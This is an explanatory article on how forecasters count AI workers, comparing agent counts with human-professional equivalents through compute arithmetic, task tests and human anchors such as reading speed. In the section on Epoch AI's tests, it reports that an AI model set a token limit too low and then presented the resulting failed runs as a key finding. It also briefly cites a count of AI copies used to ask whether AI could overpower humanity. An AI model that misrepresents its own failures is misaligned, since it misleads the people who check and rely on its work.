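# Units for forecasting the economic impact of advanced AI: human equivalents and counts of deployed agents

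## Why forecasters count AI workers, and how a count is made

Forecasts of the economic impact of advanced AI often rely on a number of "AI workers", meaning how much labour the available computers could supply. Forecasters state that number in one of two units. The first is the agent, a single running session of an AI model that acts on a task with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The second is the human-professional equivalent, the amount of AI activity that does the work one skilled person would do in the same period. The two counts can differ by orders of magnitude for the same hardware, and a reader who sees only "50 million" often cannot tell which unit is meant.

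### Labour as the limit on growth

Forecasters care about the number of AI workers because of an argument about economic growth made by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. It starts from the premise that labour limits growth. No country can double its population in a year, but a company can double its computing power in that time, as OpenAI roughly did between mid-2024 and mid-2025, when its spending on computing rose from $6 billion to $13 billion. If AI could fully substitute for human workers, the workforce could grow many times faster than it does now, and so could the economy. On this view, output cannot grow much faster than the supply of labour where labour is the scarce input, so explosive growth would require enough AI workers to add noticeably to the billions of people already at work.

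The part of the argument about chips has held up. In a November 2026 data insight listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You found that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so computing power has probably grown faster than spending.

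Current AI systems cannot do everything that people do, so they are not full substitutes for human workers. If they were, a forecast of when they would match the human workforce would depend heavily on the starting count. Using figures for September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The world has about 5 billion people of working age. If the AI workforce doubled every year, it would reach 5 billion in nine or ten years from a start of 7 million, in almost fourteen years from 400,000, and in about four years from 300 million. The uncertainty in that one count therefore moves the date by nearly a decade, before accounting for any disagreement about economics.

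A number of AI workers far too small to affect the world economy could still matter within one industry. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ roughly 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. Several million digital workers assigned to AI research would outnumber the human researchers by hundreds to one and, if they were good enough at the work, might speed up the development of their successors. So forecasters who doubt that AI will soon transform the wider economy still have a reason to count AI workers.

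### The formula

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Processing each token takes a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic, about two operations for every parameter (a number adjusted during training) that the model uses. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. In a separate analysis of this asymmetry, Epoch AI describes how doubling a model's inference compute doubles both the number of copies running and their combined output.

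Because copies scale with chips in this way, a forecaster can get a workforce by division:

**number of workers = available compute ÷ compute per worker**

The second term has two parts, at least when the forecaster works in tokens:

**compute per worker = compute per token × tokens per second that count as one worker**

An engineer can estimate the available compute and the compute per token, but the hardware doesn't determine how many tokens per second count as one worker. To set that number, a forecaster needs an anchor, which is a fact about humans used to decide how much AI activity to treat as one person. The anchor could be reading speed or the time a professional takes to do a task. Halving the tokens per second that count as one worker doubles the estimated workforce.

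The count also depends on how many hours each copy runs. A full-time equivalent is the working time of one full-time employee, taken here as 40 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so a copy that runs without a break supplies 4.2 full-time equivalents of working time, regardless of how much it gets done.

### A worked case: GPT-4 in 2023

Tom Davidson, then a senior research analyst at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a simple version of the calculation in a 2023 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy*. OpenAI had spent months training GPT-4, its best model at the time, on a very large number of chips, and it still had those chips when training ended. The calculation estimates how many copies of GPT-4 they could run.

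Davidson set out the inputs in a footnote to a post on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*:

1. Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over some 115 days, so the chips could perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
2. GPT-4 had perhaps 5 × 10¹¹ parameters. At two operations each, a token cost about 10¹² operations.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3 million tokens a second.
4. If one person corresponds to 10 tokens a second, the chips could run the equivalent of 300,000 people.

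Davidson had to infer the parameter count from a rule of thumb about how large a model should be for a given amount of training. The assumed human speed of 10 tokens a second was deliberately generous; in the interview, Davidson called it a bit faster than a person can think. Davidson also spoke there of 10 *words* a second, which is about 13 tokens and would cut the result to 225,000. The slip hardly matters in a calculation this rough, but it shows how directly the result depends on the assumed human speed.

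The first step has a more serious weakness. Davidson assumed that the chips would reach the same speed when running the model as they did in training. Chips that serve users tend to spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and Epoch AI, in its own estimate for OpenAI, assumed that they achieve only 5% to 30% of their peak speed. However, the 300,000 copies run around the clock, so counted in hours they come to about 1.3 million full-time equivalents.

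Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4 were streams of text at a human pace, without the tools and long tasks that define an agent today. GPT-4 also could not do most professional jobs at any speed, so the copies did not amount to a workforce of 300,000 people. Davidson's point was about later models. Once a company has trained one that is as productive as a human expert, the same division shows that the company can run a great many copies at once, starting the day training ends.

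GPT-4 has long been superseded, and in November 2026 Epoch AI was testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Davidson's extrapolation assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times the parameters of GPT-4 and ten times the training data, and that GPT-6 would have ten times more of each again. Each generation would then need a hundred times as much compute for training and ten times as much to produce each token, so the number of copies would grow tenfold each time, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. But the compute needed per token did not keep growing in that way. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Davidson had assumed for GPT-4. If Davidson had held the compute per token constant and kept the other assumptions, the figure for GPT-6 would have been 3 billion copies instead of 30 million.

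### From a footnote to a "country of geniuses"

Before Davidson, Holden Karnofsky had also divided training compute by the compute needed to run one copy. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, he wrote that the developer of the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to "run several hundred million copies for about a year each". He assumed 10³⁰ operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy, which gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. He didn't use tokens, and took the figure for running a copy from a report based on the computing power of biological brains. He was asking whether AI systems could overpower humanity rather than forecasting growth, and for that purpose a population equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age people was large enough to be alarming.

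Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the count to a much wider audience in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which forecast that AI companies would soon be able to run "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents", and soon afterwards run them at more than ten times human speed. His number was high partly because he assumed that the price of a token from the best models would stay roughly constant as the models improved, which has so far been the better guess.

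The phrase that caught on, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In Amodei's definition, which *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated in January 2026, the resources used to train the model run "millions of instances of it", each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based the number of instances on the size he expected computing clusters to reach by about 2027, and the speed on an observation in a footnote that AI systems could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds.

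In the 2026 essay, Amodei also gave the country a population. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the passage, which starts "Imagine, say, 50 million people", and Fortune (2026) reported it as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. The word "say" marks the number as an illustration, but people will still quote it, and it is hard to tell what it counts. If the 50 million already includes the speed advantage, 5 million instances working at ten times human speed would supply it. If each of the 50 million works at ten times human speed, the country does the work of 500 million people, even before adjusting for their greater ability.

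### Capacity, use and the choice of unit

All of these figures describe agent capacity, the number of agents that the available hardware could run at once. Agents in use, the number doing work for someone at a given time, is a separate and usually smaller quantity, partly because companies keep training after a model is finished. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI devoted about 44% of its computing power to running models and the rest to training and experiments, whereas Davidson's method assumes that every training chip is used to run agents. An agent also needs a customer with work for it to do.

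Epoch AI's own estimate combines capacity and use. It calculated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first estimated capacity from inference compute equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and gave between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimated use from some 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at about 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for software that calls the model directly, and gave around 20 trillion. Epoch AI then blended the two into a median of 19 trillion and used the blend to estimate the number of digital workers. This is reasonable as a rough measure of scale, but the hardware range is too wide to show whether OpenAI's chips were nearly all busy or mostly idle, which matters for forecasting next year's output.

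At Davidson's rate of 10 tokens a second, 19 trillion tokens a day would amount to 22 million AI workers running around the clock. Epoch AI used different reference points and estimated 7 million. It warned that this did not mean AI was doing 7 million jobs, because task coverage (the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do to an acceptable standard) was still far from complete.

Even after settling the hardware, the model and the tasks, a forecaster has to decide whether to count the running agents or convert them into people. With Davidson's 3 million tokens a second, the owner of the chips could run 300,000 agents at 10 tokens a second or 30,000 agents at 100 tokens a second. The second option has 90% fewer agents but produces the same amount of text. If each token is worth as much as a human one, those 30,000 agents do the work of 300,000 people. If the model makes and corrects so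 many mistakes that it needs 100 tokens where a person would need one, they do the work of 3,000. The company running the agents can get the count of 30,000 from its own systems, but converting it into people requires a judgment about how much human work a token is worth.

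## The human-professional equivalent

A forecaster can calculate human-professional equivalents with this formula:

**human-professional equivalents = hours of human work replaced ÷ hours one full-time employee works in the same period**

Suppose a company's agents spend a week writing market reports, and a trained analyst would need 400 hours to write reports as good. A full-time analyst works 40 hours a week, so the agents supplied ten human-professional equivalents. The result is the same whether the company ran one agent or fifty. But if the company's own analysts spent 80 hours checking and correcting the reports, the agents replaced only 320 hours of work, and the figure drops to eight.

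The unit is a rate of work. Ten equivalents for a week come to 400 hours, and the company has ten extra analysts only while the agents keep up that pace and have reports to write.

### What to fix before counting

The 400-hour figure depends on how skilled the analyst is. If a top analyst could write the same reports in 200 hours and a beginner would need 1,200, the agents are worth five top analysts or thirty beginners. The median worker is an awkward choice for specialised work, because most people could not write the reports at all, however long they had. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on paid knowledge work, using tasks from the work of industry professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A model that matches those professionals has met a much higher standard than one that matches a new graduate.

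The choice of tasks matters as much. GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that a test of the best models should instead concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most. Their test has 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. They point out that many tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model on general release. That is a good reason to choose such fields when tracking the best models, but forecasting the whole economy also requires testing ordinary work, because a model that matches a chip designer may be of little use to a town council.

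An estimate in human equivalents also depends on the standard the work has to meet. The Remote Labor Index is a set of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered, and the AI passes only if its work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. A project that narrowly misses the standard counts as a failure, even if a client could have used much of it. A forecaster who gave credit for partly usable work would estimate that the same agents amount to a larger workforce.

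Working hours and supervision are easier to state, but forecasters often leave them out. Agents that equal ten analysts on a 40-hour week equal only eight on a 50-hour week. The 80 hours of checking also reduce the count by two on a 40-hour week. Two systems can therefore produce identical reports but equal very different numbers of people if one works alone and the other needs constant correction.

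### The case for converting agents into people

The best argument for converting running agents into human equivalents comes from AI Safety Fundamentals' *Counting AGIs*, a runner-up for a prize in a 2024 course on AI governance. *Counting AGIs* defines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can autonomously do "virtually anything a human professional can do". The project set out to estimate how many AGIs the developer of the first one could run, which required deciding what counts as one AGI.

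Forecasters often picture an AI worker as a remote employee who joins a company, learns how it operates and takes on projects. Counting such workers is fine if each does about as much as a person. But one that works ten times as fast is more like ten workers, so forecasters who count agents must also track each agent's speed and capability. AI also might not come in countable units. A company could run one central system that uses more or fewer computers as the work requires, and an agent count would include that system as one worker even if it did all the company's work.

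Both points are convincing, and the way people build agents today supports them. Engineers can give a job to one agent or split it among fifty. Splitting it raises the count fiftyfold, even if the job takes just as long and the result is no better.

Conversion loses some information. Ten people do as much as one person working at ten times the speed only if the work divides into independent parts. If each step depends on the one before, an agent at ten times human speed could finish a ten-month job in one month, while ten agents at human speed would still need ten months. Forecasting how soon AI will achieve something therefore requires knowing the agents' speed as well as the number of human equivalents.

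The human in the comparison can also easily change, as it does in this project. Its definition of AGI refers to a human professional, but to give a sense of scale, the AI Safety Fundamentals team imagined 100 million AGIs, "each as productive as a typical American worker", and likened their impact to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. An extra 100 million typical workers would enlarge that workforce by 74%. An extra 100 million professionals would probably add more to output, because professionals tend to earn and produce more than the typical worker.

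### Which multipliers belong

An AI worker differs from a person in ways that might justify scaling up the count. Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds listed three differences and gave a factor for each: 3 for not needing sleep or leisure, 2 for better motivation, and 10 for faster serial speed. Together they would multiply any estimate by 60. *Counting AGIs* accepted only the factor of 3.

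The factor of 3 comes from comparing an 8-hour working day with hardware that runs for 24 hours. It is slightly low because it includes 8 hours of human work on Saturdays and Sundays. A 40-hour week gives the factor of 4.2 from the previous section. The factor also applies only to a count of the workers running at one moment. In the formula at the start of this section, the hours of work replaced already include the agents' overnight work, so multiplying by 3 would count that work twice.

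The team rejected the factor of 10 for speed because it would count speed twice. Dividing all the tokens the chips produce by the tokens that count as one worker already accounts for speed, since many slow agents and a few fast ones give the same answer if they produce the same total.

The reason for dropping the factor of 2 for motivation is more of a guess. AI workers don't get bored, but they may pursue tangents or get stuck in loops that a person would avoid, and the team thought this might cancel the advantage. It had no measurements of either effect. A forecaster who measures finished work doesn't need a multiplier for motivation, because time lost in a loop already reduces the amount of work finished.

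The project's final figures also include a multiplier of 4 for the number of AGI projects in the world and a multiplier of 2 for developers who stop training and use their training chips to run AGIs as well. Together with the factor of 3, these multiply the team's average estimate by 24, from 61 million AGIs to 1.5 billion. The average excludes the ten highest and ten lowest figures. Only the factor of 3 relates to the definition of a worker, while the other two add hardware. To compare the 1.5 billion with another forecaster's estimate for a single company, one would first divide it by 4.

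### What a token is worth

Dividing a model's tokens by a human rate treats each of its tokens as equal to one of a person's. The team dropped this assumption in its last set of estimates by adding a term it called capabilities per token. At a value of 1, the model needs as many tokens as a person would, and at 0.001 it needs a thousand times as many. The value can be above 1 on some tasks and far below 1 on others, and the team proposed using the average.

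The formula in the project puts the new term in the wrong place:

compute ÷ (compute per AGI × capabilities per token) = AGI population

Dividing by a number below 1 makes the result larger, so under this formula the workforce would grow as the tokens became less useful. The project's tables go in the right direction, with fewer AGIs at lower values, so the mistake affects only the formula. The corrected version is:

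**AGI population = compute × capabilities per token ÷ compute per AGI**

For example, one of the team's estimates for 2030 assumes chips equivalent to 102 million Nvidia H100s, each producing 2.56 tokens a second, for a total of 261 million tokens a second. It counts every 5.28 tokens a second as one worker, based on human reading speed, which gives 49.5 million AGIs. If capabilities per token are 0.1, the population is 49.5 million × 0.1, or 4.95 million.

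| Capabilities per token | Formula as printed | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 million | 49.5 million |
| 0.1 | 495 million | 4.95 million |
| 0.01 | 4.95 billion | 495,000 |
| 0.001 | 49.5 billion | 49,500 |

The team's table continues down to 0.00001, where all 102 million chips do the work of 495 people. Every row assumes the same hardware, so an estimate in human equivalents is only as reliable as the forecaster's evidence about what the tokens achieve.

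Averaging can give very different models the same value. A value of 0.1 could describe a model that can do every task but uses ten times as many tokens as a person, or one that does a tenth of all tasks as efficiently as a person and fails at the rest, however many tokens it uses. An employer could hand over whole jobs to the first model if tokens were cheap enough, but with the second, people would still have to do nine tasks out of ten.

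### Two results in mathematics

Forecasters can avoid tokens altogether by estimating how long people would have taken to produce a finished piece of work. In mathematics, the quality of the work is easy to judge if the proof has been formalised, which means rewritten in a language that a computer program can check line by line. The program either accepts the proof or rejects it.

Anthropic did this in September 2026 for Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. According to a post the company published in November, dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the complete formal proof in 11 days. For comparison, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began formalising the theorem in 2024 with five years of funding. In that time, he aimed to reduce the theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s, which would still leave part of the proof to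 formalise.

If the human project needed one person working full time for five years, the agents replaced 10,400 hours of work. A full-time employee works about 63 hours in 11 days, so the agents supplied roughly 165 human-professional equivalents. Subtracting the supervising researcher's 63 hours lowers that figure by one. But the five years come from a plan, not a measurement, and a project like this usually has many contributors. With ten people working full time, the figure would be 1,650. Uncertainty about how much human labor the project required therefore changes the estimate tenfold, even for a single task with a clear standard.

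The AI side has changed nearly as much. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 produced a machine-checkable proof of the theorem in 30 hours. A full-time employee works about seven hours in that time, so a model that does the same five years of one person's work counts as about 1,460 employees, up from 165. Some of the gain may be due to the September proof, which was public by then. Anthropic got five years of one person's work once, but it would have the equivalent of 1,460 mathematicians only if it had enough similar work to keep the model busy all year.

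No one knows how long people would take to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had found a solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they ran for about 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one full-time employee works in 423 years. To convert that running time into human equivalents, a forecaster would need to know how long mathematicians would have taken to find the same solution, and they had tried for decades without finding one. Experts could guess, but the estimate would depend entirely on their guess. For work that no person has done, it is better to report the agent-hours and leave the human equivalent blank.

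### Epoch AI's test on its own jobs

Few professional tasks come with a program that can check the result. On 17 November 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on work that Epoch's staff do and judged them by the standard Epoch sets for employees. None of the six met that standard. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

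In an earlier round in October, the researchers gave six slightly older models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

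Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in that round. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that their work met, on average, 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye would be content to automate a task at 100%. The leading models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style and was given many examples, but it put so much information into the chart that it no longer communicated well. A staff designer produced a clean and simple chart. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

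Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it, and they warn that the models may have met the easier requirements. The 65% figure therefore should not be read as 0.65 of an employee. If the AI has to meet the full standard without help, it supplies no human-professional equivalents on these tasks. If a member of staff corrects its work, the number of equivalents depends on how long the corrections take. For example, if an employee needs ten hours to do a task alone and six to repair the model's version, the model has replaced four hours of work. The pilot experiment shows why repairs can take longer than they should. Someone who checked only the write-up might have believed the finding, because discovering the mistake required going back to the individual runs.

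Epoch AI defined almost everything that the unit requires: the human, the tasks, the standard and the amount of supervision. The published scores don't include how long its staff take on each task, so they show whether a model passes but cannot be converted into a number of workers. The test also covers only a handful of tasks at one small research institute, and it leaves out work that AI already does well. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the institute now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are therefore harder for AI than the staff's work as a whole, and a forecaster who used only these results would underestimate how much of the institute's work AI already does.

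### Workers who can do only part of a job

Epoch AI's staff thus have a tool that can make their basic charts but cannot yet be trusted with their experiments. The institute's estimate of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI has a similar limit. It counts what AI could do on tasks it can already perform, so these workers are equivalent to people only on those tasks. If AI can do the tasks that fill 20% of working hours at a firm with 1,000 employees, the firm can use 200 human-professional equivalents. Any more would have nothing to do unless the firm wanted more of the same tasks done, even though people still do the other 80% of the work. How far output can grow under this limit depends on task coverage and on how easily one task can replace another in production.

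Headline figures in worker equivalents can therefore easily mislead. Many people who see "7 million digital workers" will read no further and assume that AI can do 7 million jobs. The number can be accurate if the forecaster states which tasks it covers, and Epoch AI did attach a warning of this kind, but people who repeat the number can easily leave out a separate sentence. One news story repeated Amodei's "say, 50 million people" without the "say".

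The reply works better if the unit includes the tasks. "Seven million worker equivalents on tasks that AI can already do" is clumsy, but anyone who quotes the whole phrase will include the limit. Readers still need to know what share of the economy's work those tasks make up, since 7 million equivalents mean something different if the tasks fill 5% of working hours than if they fill half. Forecasters who have an estimate of that share should give it in the same sentence as the number of worker equivalents.

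## Psychological anchors: reading, typing, thinking and the brain

A forecaster who has no finished work to time can still convert tokens into human equivalents by using the rate at which a person reads, writes or thinks in words. This rate is a psychological anchor, meaning that it comes from human mental activity. Lawyers, for example, do most of their work in words, and language models do all of theirs in words. On this reasoning, a model that produces 100 words a minute matches one lawyer who reads, writes or thinks 100 words a minute.

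The reasoning holds only if word count is a fair measure of work done and a word from the model is worth as much as a word from the lawyer.

### Four rates and one fleet

*Counting AGIs* uses four human rates. Two are averages from psychology, 52 words a minute for typing and 238 for reading. The other two come from earlier forecasters. Aschenbrenner put a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute, and Davidson put a person's writing, speech and thought together at 10 words a second.

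The team applied all four to the text that ChatGPT was producing in 2024. It started with an estimate of 13 million daily users, each receiving 15 responses of 2,000 tokens, and doubled the total because OpenAI had since reported twice as many weekly users. That comes to 780 billion tokens a day, or about 9 million a second.

| Human rate | Words a minute | Tokens a second | Workers in a fleet producing 9 million tokens a second |
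|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 52 | 1.16 | 7.76 million |
| Inner monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 75 | 1.66 | 5.42 million |
| Reading | 238 | 5.28 | 1.7 million |
| Upper estimate (Davidson) | 600 | 13.33 | 675,000 |

With the 10 tokens a second that Davidson used in the written calculation, the bottom row would be 900,000.

The fleet's token count is now badly out of date. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in September 2025 was 19 trillion tokens a day, 24 times the earlier count. That is equivalent to between 16.5 million and 190 million workers, depending on which of the same four rates is used.

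For the first AGIs, the team concluded that the population would probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions. Its individual estimates spread much further, from 7,814 to 38.6 billion, even before any discount for less useful tokens. The anchor explains little of this. Holding the human at Davidson's 13.33 tokens a second, the team got three answers for 2030:

- 7,814 AGIs, if the compute needed per token grows in step with the compute used for training
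- 19.6 million, if the model has 100 times GPT-4's parameters and runs on 102 million H100 chips
- 6.1 billion, if a token costs no more compute than it did with GPT-4

The highest answer is nearly 800,000 times the lowest, while switching from the slowest human rate to the fastest changes the result by a factor of 11.5. The team liked the first method least, but even without it the highest answer is about 300 times the lowest. For a forecast several years ahead, the cost of a token therefore matters more than the choice between reading and typing. For a fleet that already exists, the token count is roughly known, so most of the remaining disagreement is about which anchor to use.

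### Reading and typing

The reading rate has the best evidence. In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2024), Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, with most adults between 175 and 300. The figure in textbooks had long been 300. Most participants were university students, and most tests lasted a minute or two or covered a few hundred words. In one study, students read 248 words a minute and people from outside the university read 218.

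Brysbaert was interested in ordinary reading, so he included studies of people reading for comprehension or for fun. He left out proofreading and studying a text to retrieve facts, which make up much of professional reading. Ronald Carver, a reading researcher whose work Brysbaert reviews, put reading to learn at 200 words a minute and reading to memorise at 138. Brysbaert found no evidence for separate speeds of this kind, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it for a word, so Carver's figures may be wrong. But if lawyers did read contracts at 138 words a minute, the slower speed would raise the human equivalent of the 9 million tokens a second from 1.7 million lawyers to 2.9 million.

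Reading speed is also an odd match for this fleet, because it measures a person's input and the 9 million tokens are model output. On Amodei's rough figures, models process input text about ten times as fast as they generate output.

The typing rate matches the average of 51.56 words a minute that Dhakal, Feit and colleagues found in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018). They recruited 168,960 volunteers through a typing-test website, three quarters of them aged 11 to 30. Each volunteer memorised and typed 15 short sentences, one at a time, as quickly and accurately as possible. The slowest tenth typed less than about 26 words a minute and the fastest tenth more than 78. Dhakal and colleagues chose a copying task to study finger movements without the thinking that goes into composing, editing and proofreading. The rate therefore leaves out the thinking that employers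 pay professionals for.

Nobody keeps up that speed at work, either. A person typing 52 words a minute through a 40-hour week would write about 125,000 words, more than many novels contain. An analyst who finishes 5,000 words of reports in a week averages about two words a minute, and at that rate the 2024 fleet would equal 194 million analysts. The estimate also depends on the keyboard. Walter (2019) reports in *Young People on Cellphones Are Catching Up* that people typing on a phone with both thumbs average about 38 words a minute. At that speed, the fleet would equal 10.7 million workers, 37% more than with a normal keyboard.

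### Thinking

Thinking speed should be the better anchor because thinking is closer to the work, but it is much harder to measure. Aschenbrenner assumed a round 75 words a minute, about half the speed of an audiobook, which Brysbaert puts at 140 to 180. Epoch AI used 380 words a minute in part of its estimate.

Experiments suggest that people think in full sentences at close to the rate they speak. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) asked 20 adults to produce the first sentence that came to mind, sometimes aloud and sometimes silently, and to time themselves. The silent sentences were only slightly faster. *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech* describes three experiments in which people counted aloud and in their heads. Those who counted quickly aloud also counted quickly in silence.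 People got further when counting silently in only one of the three experiments.

At the other extreme, a study abstract reposted on a blog as *inner speech can clock in at 4000 words per minute* describes people silently solving verbal problems. Afterwards they reported their clipped inner speech, then expanded it into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. The full statement was equivalent to more than 4,000 words a minute, but the participants only put it into those words later, when explaining a thought that had taken a moment.

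Both results can be right, because inner speech comes in more than one form. *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space* (Loevenbruck, 2018) distinguishes expanded inner speech, which uses whole sentences, from a condensed form in which people drop sounds, words and grammar that they don't need in order to understand themselves. A forecaster has no obvious way to choose between the two forms. If a person thinks at 160 words a minute, the 2024 fleet is equivalent to 2.5 million people, but if a person thinks at 4,000, it is equivalent to about 100,000.

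People also spend much of their time not thinking in words. In the research that Loevenbruck reviews, participants carried a beeper that went off at random and noted what was in their mind just before each beep. In the most careful studies, inner speech turned up in about 26% of the samples, and the rest consisted of images, feelings, sensations and thoughts without words or symbols. An earlier study of students found some inner monologue in 51% of samples. If someone thinks at 160 words a minute for 26% to 51% of the time, the average is between 42 and 82 words a minute, so Aschenbrenner's 75 is a reasonable guess for a typical person. However, the share ranged from near zero to nearly 100% between individuals, and some participants reported no inner speech. Using their rate of zero as the human rate would make the estimated AI workforce infinite, even though they presumably do their jobs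 as well as anyone else.

*Counting AGIs* suggests averaging the total words a person types, reads and thinks over time, but then uses each rate separately. Suppose a professional spends two hours of an eight-hour day reading at 238 words a minute, one hour typing at 52, and five hours on other work, with inner speech at 160 words a minute for 26% of those five hours. The total is about 44,000 words, or 92 a minute, which is 2.04 tokens a second. At that rate, the 2024 fleet is equal to 4.4 million people. This is probably the most sensible way to use word rates, but it gives time spent reading the wrong documents as much weight as time spent reading the right ones.

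### Ten bits a second

Words are a poor unit for measuring the work of a surgeon or a chess player. A more general unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, compared very different human activities in bits and found that people operate at about 10 bits a second.

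For typing, they start with an advanced typist, who copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each new character carries only about 1 bit of information, which gives 10 bits a second. An average typist, at 52 words a minute, would manage only 4.3. For perception, they used competitors who study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a competitor who memorises one in 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. Their other results run from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

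A token of English is three quarters of a word, or about 3.75 characters if words average five letters, as this calculation assumes. At one bit per character, it carries roughly 3.75 bits. Ten bits a second is then 2.7 tokens a second, which makes the 2024 fleet equivalent to 3.4 million people. This falls between the typing and reading figures, as expected, because the calculation recovers a typist's speed.

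Measuring in bits does exclude some irrelevant variation. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty a person can eliminate per second about the outcome of a task. Which key a typist presses counts because it changes the text, but how hard they press it doesn't. However, the measure doesn't account for how much an outcome matters. A doctor who spends an hour deciding between two equally likely treatments settles one bit, while the advanced typist copies 36,000 bits in the same time.

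Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times more than appears in behaviour, and they regard the gap as largely unexplained. Word counts measure only the brain's output, and some forecasters prefer to count the processing behind it.

### The brain as an anchor

A forecaster can avoid counting words by estimating how much computing power would match a human brain, then dividing the total computing power of the available chips by that amount. Most estimates of this kind rely on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The one he trusted most starts from the brain's mechanisms. Neurons communicate by sending brief electrical spikes across connections called synapses, and he estimated that spikes cross the brain's synapses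 between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ times a second in total. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to imitate the effect of each crossing, matching the whole brain takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Within that range, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. The table applies his low, central and high values to the chips that trained GPT-4 and to the fleet that *Counting AGIs* expected for 2030. Davidson calculated that the GPT-4 chips performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and *Counting AGIs* expected the 2030 fleet to perform 2.2 × 10²².

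| Operations a second to match one brain | GPT-4's training chips | *Counting AGIs* fleet for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low) | 300,000 people | 2.2 billion people |
| 10¹⁵ (central) | 3,000 people | 22 million people |
| 10¹⁷ (high) | 30 people | 220,000 people |

At 10²¹, the whole fleet for 2030 would amount to 22 people. Other estimates are lower than Carlsmith's central value. The LessWrong post *thoughts on hardware compute requirements for agi* argues that 10¹⁴, close to what a single gaming graphics card can do, is already a very conservative upper bound. A commenter accepted a similar number of spikes but objected that graphics chips run brain-like circuits very differently from brains, where few connections are active at any moment.

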